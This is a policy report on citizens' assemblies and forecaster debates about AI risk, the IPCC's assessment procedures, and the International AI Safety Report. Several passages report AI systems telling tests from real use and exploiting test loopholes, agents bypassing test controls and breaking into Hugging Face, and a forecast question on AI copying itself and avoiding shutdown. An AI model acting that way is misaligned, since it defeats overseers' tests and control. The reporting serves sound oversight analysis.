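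The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. From these, 734 people answered a questionnaire and 177 said they could attend for four days. The volunteers were more educated than the other respondents and less often on the political right. The organisers then drew 40 names from the volunteers, adjusting each person's chances to make the group more typical, but they could not adjust for the nine in ten who never replied. The adjustment over-corrected for education, since 37.5% of the final group had a degree, compared with 44% of those who answered the questionnaire.

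Participants spent the first day learning about AI and then chose the issues themselves. They made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, help for people changing careers, labels for work made by humans, and action against cybercrime. They also asked for limits on AI's power to make decisions on its own, under the slogan "AI, good servant, bad master". In the earlier questionnaire, 63% had been very or extremely concerned about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly published its proposals but no second survey, so it is impossible to say whether learning more made members more or less worried about this.

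Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* (2023) was a much smaller exercise, held during Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. The Sortition Foundation, which selects people for such events, recruited 12 members of the public. They attended events around the summit, questioned experts and presented recommendations at the end of the week. With 12 people, one person changing their mind shifts the result by eight percentage points, so the recommendations are better evidence of what people can understand in a week than of what the British public would think if informed.

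The Engaged California programme invited all of the state's residents to contribute ideas on AI from May 2026. The strongest support went to holding companies accountable for harm, limiting AI's use of resources, and setting rules for where it can be used safely, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), published by Newsroom America. An open invitation gives everyone a say, but it attracts people who already care about the subject, and an organised group can easily fill it with supporters, which is harder to do when participants are selected at random.

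The governor's office said the Californian recommendations would help guide policy, but experience suggests some caution about such promises. Leighninger (2026) writes in *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy* that over three decades, technically excellent processes have often produced thoughtful recommendations that "quietly go nowhere", while more modest ones have sometimes changed policy. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) wants a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to help slow the development of dangerous systems. This assembly would address a subject that Stanford's polls did not cover, but it would still need a government or company to act on its decisions.

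### The forecasters who did not converge

An hour's talk or a weekend's discussion can change the views of people with no firm opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* shows that specialists who already know the arguments are much harder to persuade.

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023 the institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were specialists in the field. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. Both groups read background material, made forecasts, and debated online and in video calls for weeks.

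At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The gap in percentage points shrank by a fifth, but the concerned estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptical one. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the debate. The institute concluded that a lack of engagement or understanding was probably not the main reason for the disagreement.

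Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their forecasts. They focused on questions whose answers would be known by 2030, such as whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even one of the best cruxes was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. A dramatic test result might change a sceptic's forecast a lot, but a sceptic who thinks that result improbable will expect little change on average.

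The two groups were much closer when asked about a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such things could happen and how far humanity could respond in time, which a minister who saw only the 20% and 0.12% figures would miss.

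The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it cannot show how specialists in general respond to debate. It also took place before AI agents had broken into any company's systems, so asking the same people again now would be well worthwhile.

### Is agreement a good sign?

The forecasters' study did not produce agreement, but it showed more precisely where the two sides disagreed and identified evidence that both would watch for, which is useful to a government deciding what to test. Scientists who have taken part in other adversarial collaborations describe similar benefits. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of those surveyed reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Many in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did.

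People can also agree for bad reasons. Members of a small group may defer to whoever sounds most certain, or they may all have read the same misleading briefing. At the Harvard event, most of the people who changed their estimates moved towards the speaker's view. They may have been right to do so, but their agreement with the speaker doesn't show that they were.

Researchers can measure the quality of a discussion separately from its outcome. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Revel (2026) assigned 1,173 Americans to 391 groups of three. Before the discussion, some participants thought the issue through with a chatbot that asked questions without pushing a view, some reflected alone, and some did neither. Revel then scored the discussions on how well people justified their claims, whether they respected counterarguments, and how hard they tried to find common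 ground.

Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups with no preparation. If scores follow a bell curve, about 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the average unprepared group. This improvement was modest, and it was largest where people disagreed. Participants also reported understanding the opposing side's reasoning better, though a stronger test would ask them to write out that reasoning and have the other side mark it. A test about AI risk could also ask a question from the forecasters' study, which is what people would have to see by 2030 to change their minds.

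### Whether the effects last

The experiments on AI risk messages measured people's opinions in the same session as the message. Broader research on persuasion suggests that much of the change in opinion would fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes a follow-up with 2,782 people five to ten months after an AI system or a skilled human had tried to change their attitudes. The AI system's effect had shrunk substantially, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

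The effects of deliberation might last longer, since participants spend hours working out their own reasons. Fishkin, in *Scaling dialogue for democracy*, followed up participants in a large poll on climate and energy a year later, during the 2022 midterm elections, and argued that organised deliberation could in theory produce more deliberative voters. But the public has been arguing about climate policy for decades, while AI is changing fast. An informed opinion about AI formed in November 2025 would not have taken into account the break-ins by AI agents the following summer, and someone who held exactly the same view a year later might have stopped following the subject. For AI, it matters more whether people keep the ability to judge new evidence than whether they keep the same opinion, and none of these studies tested that ability.

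### Who writes the briefing

Whoever writes the briefing for a deliberative poll has a great deal of influence, because it is the first detailed account of the subject that many participants have read. Stanford therefore has outsiders check its material. An advisory committee vetted the briefings for the chatbot poll, and academics and nonprofits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted those for the poll on agents.

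Checking the text for balance does not correct a slanted agenda. Meta chose the four countries for the chatbot poll, and participants debated how chatbots should behave towards their users. They could not vote on whether companies should build more powerful systems, because no proposal covered it. The Swiss assembly avoided this problem by letting citizens choose the issues. But its host does AI research, and one of the proposals was for long-term public funding of research. The citizens may well have wanted that anyway, but this would be easier to believe if the assembly had had a different host. The problem is worse when people discuss proposals with a chatbot. More than half of the proposals that Hewitt and colleagues had people discuss with AI models were about how AI chatbots should work.

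Balance is also hard to define when specialists are as far apart as the forecasters were. An organiser who gave the two groups equal time might leave participants thinking the risk was about 10%, a figure neither group believed. Dividing the time by how many specialists hold each view would require deciding who counts as a specialist, and the forecasters' study had already split between people who knew AI well and people who were good at forecasting. Organisers could avoid some of these arguments by starting from a published scientific assessment that experts from many countries had already debated, and asking its critics to write the replies.

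## The climate panel as a model for scientific assessment

The best-known assessment of that kind comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up in 1988. More than a thousand volunteer scientists read published research on climate change, judge its quality and write reports for governments, but the IPCC does no research of its own. The reports come out every five to seven years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN fails to agree on climate science report* (2026). The IPCC shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2007. Some people want a similar panel for AI.

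The panel's members are governments rather than scientists, and nearly every country belongs to it. Their delegates make the main decisions by consensus and elect a bureau of scientists to run the work. Three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it.

### From outline to final draft

An IPCC report begins with a meeting of experts and officials who sketch an outline. Under the panel's procedures (IPCC, 2013), governments then decide whether to go ahead, and they agree on the scope, schedule and budget. The outline matters because authors cannot easily add a subject later. Oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed even the words "fossil fuel".

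Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The bureau members in charge of each working group choose among the nominees, and can add other experts whose publications they know. The authors should represent a range of scientific views, include both newcomers and veterans, and normally include at least two people from developing countries. Nomination is a weak point. The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, reviewed the whole process in *Climate change assessments* (2010). Scientists from developing countries told its reviewers that their governments did not always nominate the best people, either for political reasons or because officials did not know who the best people were.

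Outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the first draft. The authors revise it, and then experts and governments have at least eight weeks to comment on the second draft. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who check that the authors have dealt with the comments properly. The drafts of the 2007 fourth assessment report received 90,000 comments. When a report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' answers, so anyone can see which objections the authors rejected.

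### Approval line by line

Governments "accept" the chapters as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account, without discussing them line by line (IPCC, 2024). They "approve" the summary for policymakers, which means that delegates discuss every line, with the authors present, until they all agree. Delegates can ask for different wording, but the authors can refuse a change that contradicts the chapters.

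The main advantage is that a government that has agreed to every sentence cannot easily reject the science later. But people who answered the InterAcademy Council's questionnaire had more concerns about this step than about any other. The sessions last several days and often end with an all-night meeting, which favours large delegations and people who can work without sleep. Many respondents also worried that governments had political motives for the changes they proposed.

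Governments do not always weaken a summary's warnings. A Dutch government agency found that the 2007 summary on the effects of climate change focused more on harm than the chapters did, and governments had agreed to this emphasis. Most ministers will read only the summary, so which findings it includes may matter more than how any one of them is worded.

### Calibrated language

People disagree about what words such as "likely" mean, so the IPCC gives its authors a fixed vocabulary. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a version with two scales.

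The first scale is for confidence. Authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to judge their confidence in the finding on five levels, from very low to very high. If the evidence is limited and the agreement low, they report only the two ratings. Confidence is a judgment of how well founded a finding is, not a probability.

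The second scale expresses probability. Authors can use it when measurements, models or expert judgment support a number and their confidence in that number is high or very high.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

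The bands overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Authors who have a more exact range should give it instead of the term. They should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask authors to explain in the chapter how they reached each rating. They warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that authors write down their own estimates before any discussion.

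The fixed vocabulary only partly solves the problem. The InterAcademy Council cited research in which people interpreted the probability terms very differently even when they had the definitions, and it recommended printing the numbers next to the words.

### A finding about AI in the panel's language

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by Hoes and Gilardi, reports experiments on the immediate effect of a few AI headlines on American and British adults. An IPCC author using the finding would first have to narrow the title's general claim to what the experiments tested.

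The next step is to rate the evidence, and "medium evidence" seems right. The three experiments were large and preregistered, but they came from one team using one method, and robust evidence normally comes from several independent lines of research. One experiment also showed weak signs of a distraction effect that did not appear in the largest.

Agreement is also medium. The results mostly match one another, but a few experiments by the same two people cannot show that a field agrees. The finding would then read:

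> Reading a few headlines about existential risk from AI does not, in the short term, reduce American and British adults' concern about AI's immediate harms (*medium confidence*).

Another author might choose "low confidence", since the guidance leaves some room for judgment. "High confidence" would need similar results from other teams, preferably with people who had followed the debate for months.

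None of the probability terms would be justified. The experiments measured how far average ratings moved, and failing to find a drop does not show a 90% chance that there was none. With a suitable statistical analysis, an author might be able to write that any drop was "very likely" smaller than a certain size.

On whether talk of extinction distracts parliaments and regulators, which the experiments did not test, the author could write only "limited evidence, low agreement".

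The probability terms can mislead even when they summarise numerical estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the final estimates of existential catastrophe were 20% from the concerned group and 0.12% from the sceptics, and both fall in the "unlikely" band. An official who read only that word would miss the disagreement and might think the experts had reached a reassuring consensus. Printing both estimates with the note "limited evidence, low agreement" would be much better.

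### The Himalayan glacier error

The 2007 report on the effects of climate change contained a serious mistake. Its chapter on Asia stated that if warming continued at its current rate, the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high". The next sentence contradicted this by saying that their area would shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The chapter cited a 2005 report by WWF, an environmental campaign group, instead of research from a scientific journal. It also used "very high" to describe likelihood, when the panel's term referred to a level of confidence.

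The InterAcademy Council could trace what went wrong because the IPCC had kept every comment. None of the six experts who reviewed the section in the first draft criticised it. David Saltz, who reviewed the second draft, pointed out the contradiction between the two sentences. The authors' note on his comment reads "Missed to clarify this one". Another reviewer, Hayley Fowler, named studies suggesting that some glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing. The authors noted that they had been unable to obtain the studies and would consider them for the final version. The review editors did not have the claim removed, and it stayed in the final version.

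The Indian government did better when it commented on the draft summary for policymakers. It called the claim "a very drastic conclusion" and asked for it to be supported with a reference or deleted. The authors cut the passage. A government probably helped to keep an error out of the part that ministers read, even though governments have a reputation for interfering with the science.

In a January 2010 statement, IPCC (2010), the panel's leaders admitted that the paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and that its writers had not properly applied the panel's standards of evidence. They maintained that the report's broader conclusion about shrinking glaciers was sound. The InterAcademy Council criticised the statement for coming more than a month after the mistake had become widely known and for not plainly admitting an error. The Dutch agency found that the report's main conclusions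 still stood. Even so, polls in the United States and Britain showed falling confidence in climate science, although a leak of climate scientists' emails had caused a separate scandal shortly before.

### The 2010 review and the conflict-of-interest rules

In March 2010 the UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council to review the panel's procedures. The council's committee of 12 found that the process had been successful overall but that authors and review editors did not always follow the rules. It recommended a small executive committee to act between plenary sessions, more active review editors, faster responses to reported errors and a policy on conflicts of interest.

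The committee also found that authors had expressed high confidence in claims with little evidence, for example that harvests in some African countries could fall "by up to 50%" by 2020. The phrase "up to" makes such a claim almost impossible to disprove. "As little as" has the same effect in the AIGS Canada forecast of smarter-than-human AI. Other statements by the climate panel were too vague to disprove. In the 2007 report, "high confidence" had meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues addressed the main points of this criticism and separated confidence from probability.

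In 2010 the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its chair or authors. Some people had questioned the chair's work as an adviser to energy companies, but the committee did not investigate the matter. In May 2011 governments adopted a policy and set up the executive committee, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–13 May 2011* (2011). They agreed on the detailed procedures that November.

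The panel's current conflict of interest policy (IPCC, 2016) covers its leaders, authors, review editors and professional support staff. Under the policy, a conflict of interest is a current interest, usually financial or professional, that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. The policy treats bias separately. An author who holds a strong opinion but would gain nothing personally from a particular conclusion has no conflict of interest, but the people choosing the team should balance that author with others who hold different views.

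Authors fill in a disclosure form before they start and report any changes each year. Someone with a conflict of interest can, for example, sell the investment or stay out of the relevant discussions. If the conflict cannot be resolved, the author normally has to leave. A committee can make an exception for someone whose contribution is unique, but it must publish the conflict and its reasons for the exception. The forms stay confidential, so outsiders have to trust the people who check them.

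### The ozone and biodiversity panels

Other bodies have adopted the IPCC's procedures. IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, also has governments approve its summaries line by line and accept the chapters as a whole.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has three assessment panels, which cover the science of ozone loss, its environmental effects, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals that cause it. They produce full assessments about every four years, and the technology panel also reports every year. Governments set the questions and decide what to do with the answers, but they do not negotiate the text line by line, as they do with the climate panel's summaries for policymakers.

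The technology panel answers much narrower questions than the IPCC. It might have to say whether a substitute for a refrigerant works in hot climates, what it costs and how soon factories could switch. The people who know these things usually work for companies that make or use the chemicals, so the panel and its committees include many industry experts alongside academics and officials. A firefighting engineer can say which uses of a banned gas have no substitute, but an atmospheric chemist probably could not.

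Industry experts may exaggerate the difficulty of change, or recommend the substitute their employer sells. Mixing makers of rival products with users and officials gives each a chance to catch the others exaggerating. The InterAcademy Council reported in 2010 that members of some of the panels had to avoid conflicts of interest under a code of conduct, but did not have to fill in disclosure forms. Governments adopted disclosure guidelines for the technology panel two years later.

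The ozone panels also had an easier subject. The treaty covers a limited list of chemicals, and companies found substitutes for most of them. Advanced AI has thousands of uses, and its developers compete to make it more capable. But some questions about AI are narrow enough for this approach. For instance, a committee of engineers could work out how long it would take to shut down a data centre safely in an emergency. Sobel's amendment would have let British ministers order such a shutdown. Some of those engineers would have to come from companies that run data centres.

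### Influence on policy and the fight over dates

The IPCC's effect on policy is hard to measure. Its first report, in 1990, contributed to the UN climate convention of 1992, and the InterAcademy Council credits the panel's assessments with informing national and international policy. Yet annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1990. This rise does not prove that the panel failed, because the panel does not prescribe policy and nobody knows what governments would have done without it.

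Governments' behaviour suggests they expect the reports to matter. In October 2026 they failed for the sixth time to agree on when to publish the next set, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Some countries want all three reports out in time for a formal review of climate action that ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal in favour of publishing the reports on effects and on limiting emissions after that review.

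The case for waiting is reasonable, because the authors were selected only in August 2025 and would have less than three years to write the reports by the deadline. According to Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, those who favour waiting also object to "politicising" the science by fitting it to the review. But countries have argued about the dates at six meetings, which suggests they think someone may act on the reports.

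The dispute also left the panel short of money. On December 4 governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off talks on the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, said work could continue only "under very difficult conditions".

If an AI panel had the climate panel's rules, a government that expected unwelcome findings could also hold up its schedule or budget without disputing anything in its reports. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, would have as much reason to do this as oil-producing countries have on climate.

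### What an AI panel could borrow

The IPCC's timetable would not work for frontier AI. If a panel on that timetable had chosen its authors in August 2025 to publish in spring 2028, the hack of Hugging Face would have happened about a third of the way through. The panel would have had to rewrite its chapter on AI agents, which would probably still be out of date on publication.

The IPCC is slow mainly because volunteers with other jobs have to cover a whole field, not because its review is careful. The two main rounds of review normally take about 16 weeks in total, and governments then get one more chance to comment on the summary. The InterAcademy Council produced its own report faster. Its committee started work in May 2010, met three times, took evidence from more than 400 people, sent its draft to 12 outside experts and published by the end of August. An AI panel could do the same for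 one question at a time, such as whether third-party tests catch dangerous behaviour before release.

An AI panel would find it harder to get evidence than the IPCC does. Much of climate science relies on temperature records, ice cores and other data that rival teams can examine, and the physics behind it is well established. Companies hold much of the best evidence about advanced AI, including test results on unreleased models and records of what their agents did. IPCC reviewers can ask to see unpublished material that a draft cites. An AI company might let a panel quote a test result but refuse to let reviewers see the model or the full records.

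The climate panel has some experience with weaker sources. In its third assessment, journal articles made up 84% of the references on physical science but only 36% of those on limiting emissions, where authors relied more on company reports, industry publications and government statistics. An AI panel's evidence would be closer to that on limiting emissions. It could borrow the climate panel's rule that authors must judge the quality of each non-journal source themselves, and add a rule that no high-confidence finding should depend on a company result that no outsider has checked. The glacier error shows the risk of taking a report from an interested organisation on trust.

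The distinction between bias and conflict of interest would be especially useful. A professor with no stake in any AI company who is convinced that AI will cause human extinction has a bias, as does one who is convinced that it won't. The panel could appoint both. An Anthropic or OpenAI employee with shares in the company has a conflict when judging whether its models are safe. Excluding all such people would deprive the panel of much of the relevant knowledge, so the ozone panels' approach is probably better for technical questions. Company staff could explain how training and testing work and review drafts for mistakes, but would leave the room when others rate the safety of their employer's products.

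An AI panel would need to tighten the IPCC's conflict-of-interest rules in one respect. They cover only current interests, so an author has to disclose a pending job application to a company but not a hope of working there next year. AI researchers often move between universities and companies, so the panel should also ask about recent employment and bar authors from joining a company for a year or so after assessing it.

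An AI panel could easily adopt the climate panel's calibrated language, along with a related rule in its guidance, which is to rate findings separately when one depends on another. The AI panel might have low confidence that within five years companies will build systems able to do all AI research, but high confidence that existing safety tests would be inadequate for such systems. A minister could then prepare better tests without deciding which forecast to believe. If the panel gave both findings a single rating, the second would look as doubtful as the first.

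Line-by-line approval by governments is the hardest part of the climate panel's process to copy. It makes a report more legitimate, in Cash and colleagues' sense, but it takes time that an AI panel doesn't have and lets a few countries block a sentence. The UN's scientific panel on AI doesn't use it. Governments could instead help choose the questions and send written comments, which the panel would publish with the authors' replies. That process would have let the Indian government challenge the glacier claim. But a president who disliked the result could dismiss it more easily, because no diplomat from that country would have agreed to the text.

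## The International AI Safety Report

Governments have backed the International AI Safety Report since 2023. It was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) by Mila, the Montreal research institute that helps run the report. But its founders did not adopt the panel's practice of line-by-line government approval, and they gave the final decision on the text to one scientist, Yoshua Bengio.

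The report's mandate came from the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the attending countries, the EU and the UN agreed to support a shared review of the science. The British government then commissioned Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

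| Publication | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | To inform the Seoul summit |
| First full edition | January 2025 | To inform the Paris summit |
| First key update | October 2025 | To cover new capabilities and what they mean for risk |
| Second key update | November 2025 | To cover progress in managing risks |
| Second full edition | February 3, 2026 | To inform the Delhi summit |

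Each full edition covers what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how people might manage the risks. In the report, "general-purpose AI" means systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and the report focuses on the most capable ones.

### Who controls the text

The British government published the report's rules in February 2024 as *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. The chair decides the scope, chooses the writers and settles the wording. An advisory panel nominated by governments comments on drafts and must meet at least twice for each report. For the second edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one panel member, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

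The second edition had 33 writers besides Bengio, led by Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. None listed an AI developer as their employer. Outside specialists read early drafts on their own subjects. A complete draft then went to the panel, 24 senior advisers, companies and civil society groups (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The writers used the comments "where appropriate". A secretariat of nine people at Britain's AI Security Institute and five at Mila handled the administration.

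Outside accounts sometimes overstate the governments' role. For the first full edition, 30 countries and three international bodies nominated only the 33 panel members, and Bengio appointed the writers. Mila, however, described the edition as the work of 96 experts nominated by those countries and bodies. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* credits the second edition to more than 100 authors, about three times as many as were on the writing team.

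If panel members disagree about a draft, the chair and secretariat look for wording that everyone can accept. If they fail, the chair decides, and any member who still objects can have the objection printed in the report. The interim report of May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), included two objections from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, on a page headed "Differing views". He thought the report's tone was "excessively negative" and might leave policymakers feeling that nothing they did would help. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

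Ireland's objection got half a page at the back of the AI report, whereas in the climate panel Ireland could have held up the summary until the wording changed. Because no government could block the AI report, Bengio's team could publish within six months of starting work, and no government could demand softer language in exchange for its agreement. But no government has committed itself to the findings. Unlike the climate panel, Bengio's team does not appear to publish the review comments it receives, so apart from a few printed objections, outsiders cannot see what governments and companies asked for or what the writers rejected.

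### The United States drops out

*International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, Britain's announcement of the panel, highlighted the United States and China as members. The US Department of Commerce supplied the American nominee for the interim report and the first full edition. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* panel list of July 4, 2025, still included Abby Warren, a lawyer from the department. By February 2026, the list had no American entry, though the other 29 countries remained.

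Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department did not explain why. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, so the decision may have reflected a general retreat from international bodies more than any objection to the report itself.

The US government did not endorse the second edition, but this made little difference to the content. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed it, and many of its writers work at American universities. The government had no veto over the wording and could only withdraw. The lack of endorsement does weaken the report's legitimacy. Most of the leading developers are American, and a US official who dislikes a finding can now point out that the government never endorsed the report.

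### Biological weapons, from one edition to the next

The interim report was fairly reassuring about biological weapons. Bengio wrote that general-purpose AI systems "do not present a clear current threat" in biology. The report considered whether AI gave a malicious person "uplift", meaning more help in obtaining a dangerous pathogen than the internet already gave. It described the evidence as mixed, citing two studies, one of them marked as company work, and noted that nobody had tested whether AI could help with practical laboratory tasks. It did not assess chemical weapons because there was too little research.

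Eight months later, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) described new experiments in which an AI system sometimes wrote better plans for producing biological weapons than human experts with internet access. One company had raised its biological risk rating for its best model from "low" to "medium". The report added that a real attempt would still need substantial resources and expertise, and that much of the relevant research was classified.

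During 2025, three leading developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through their own tests that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The second key update reported this in November, and the second edition repeated it. By then, AI systems matched or beat experts on tests such as troubleshooting virology protocols, which is close to the laboratory help that nobody had tested in May 2024. Written tests don't measure whether someone can work with live virus in a laboratory, so the second edition left open how much the difficulty of getting materials would hinder someone with good instructions.

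Between 2024 and 2026, the burden of proof shifted. The International AI Safety Report first said there was no clear evidence that AI helped, and later said developers could not rule out that it did. Both statements could be true of the same model. Most of the change surely comes from better models and new experiments, but some comes from asking a more cautious question.

The phrase "could not rule out" also leaves a minister unsure how likely meaningful help is, since it fits a 1% chance as well as a 50% chance. The report expresses uncertainty in ordinary words rather than on a fixed scale like the climate panel's. With such a scale, the writers could have rated the evidence and agreement for the claim that AI improves a novice's plans, and separately for the claim that it makes a completed weapon more likely. The first claim would have rated much higher.

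The second edition added forecasts of AI capabilities, made with the Forecasting Research Institute, and four OECD scenarios for progress to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. These are useful for estimating how capable AI systems will become, but much less useful for estimating how likely anyone is to use them to make a weapon.

In May 2024, the International AI Safety Report found that attackers could typically get round a model's defences with "low to moderate effort". By February 2026 this had become harder, though users could still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. But Bengio and colleagues also found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. This made tests, the main way of checking defences, less reliable, so a government could not assume that a better score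 meant better defences.

### Overtaken by events

The writers finished the first full edition on December 5, 2024. Before it came out at the end of January, OpenAI announced results for a model called o3, which did far better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio added a two-page note at the front, admitting that he had recently thought one of these results was out of reach and asking readers to bear the new capabilities in mind when they read the risk assessments.

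The International AI Safety Report also has key updates because a single report each year could not keep up with the field, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. An update covers less ground, so its writers can finish it sooner. The November 2025 update dealt only with managing risks. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, it found that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, but that it was uncertain how well the frameworks worked.

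The second edition covered evidence published before December 2025, about two months before its release. That is very quick for a document with more than 100 contributors, but several of its statements about capabilities still became outdated within the year.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. By December 2026 agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a lower standard than "reliably", so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but that difference cannot explain such a large gap.

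The report's judgments on hacking changed with every edition. The interim report found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. By January 2025, AI had found a previously unknown flaw in widely used software with human help. The second edition described a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, but it left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more. OpenAI and Hugging Face had both reviewed that edition, and five months after it came out, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

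The report's most reassuring claim, that current AI lacked the capabilities to pose a loss-of-control risk, hardly changed for two years. The interim report and the first full edition both described a "broad consensus" on this point. The second edition's executive summary dropped the word "consensus" but kept the claim: "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". By September 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI was warning that safeguards were "unravelling", according to International Business Times UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026).

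Whether the hack proved the sentence wrong depends on the definition of loss of control. The second edition counts only cases where AI operates outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". By that standard, a break-in that people noticed and stopped is not a loss of control. The July agents come much closer under a broader definition that requires only that people cannot reliably direct or constrain a system. A minister who read only the executive summary in February would probably not have expected the July hack, even though it warned that tests might miss dangerous capabilities.

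The writers could have avoided much of this by dating the claims most likely to become outdated. For example, they could have written that current systems lacked the capabilities as of December 2025, and then listed the results that would change their minds, as the forecasters in the adversarial collaboration tried to do.

### Money and the next edition

Britain has provided most of the visible support for the report. It commissioned the report, houses most of the secretariat and owns the copyright. The first full edition appeared in the research series of Britain's science department, which Mila credits with supporting the work. The British government does not seem to have published the report's cost.

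Relying on one government avoids budget negotiations with dozens of others, which caused trouble for the climate panel in 2026. But it also means that a single British spending review could end the project. The AI Security Institute, which runs the secretariat, also tests advanced models, so it produces some of the evidence that the writers have to judge. Bengio wrote that Britain had agreed to the scientists' complete independence, and there is no sign that it has interfered. Still, a fund with several contributors would give suspicious governments less reason to complain.

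There is also no clear public commitment to a third edition. On the web page for *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the British government promises that "updates and future reports" will appear on the report's own website, but gives no date. The report's timetable has so far followed the summits, so its future depends partly on whether governments keep holding them.

### Who has used it

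Praise for the report is easy to find. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the second edition, and the Delhi summit was to showcase it. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) summarises the findings and names Australia's nominee to the panel. Panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, so this official circulation is partly by design. It shows that governments know the report exists, but not that they use it to make decisions.

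The Paris summit of February 2025 was the report's first test, because the first full edition came out less than two weeks earlier to inform it, and the results were poor. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a leaked draft of the summit's statement alluded only in passing to the aims agreed at Bletchley. *The Times* reported that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, AI's environmental effects and the United Nations. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said, "I am not here to talk about AI safety". Britain, the report's main backer, refused to sign the final statement, partly because it found the text too vague about global governance.

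The summit had a full scientific assessment to draw on, but it focused less on safety than the Bletchley summit, which had none. Much of this was due to the American position, which the report had not changed.

Other documents give better evidence that the report is used. The school framework from the European Commission and the OECD cites the first full edition. California's 2025 expert report on frontier AI policy also cites it, and legislators drew on the Californian report for SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer were lead writers of the Californian report and also helped write the second edition, so ideas may have passed between the reports through shared writers as much as through citations.

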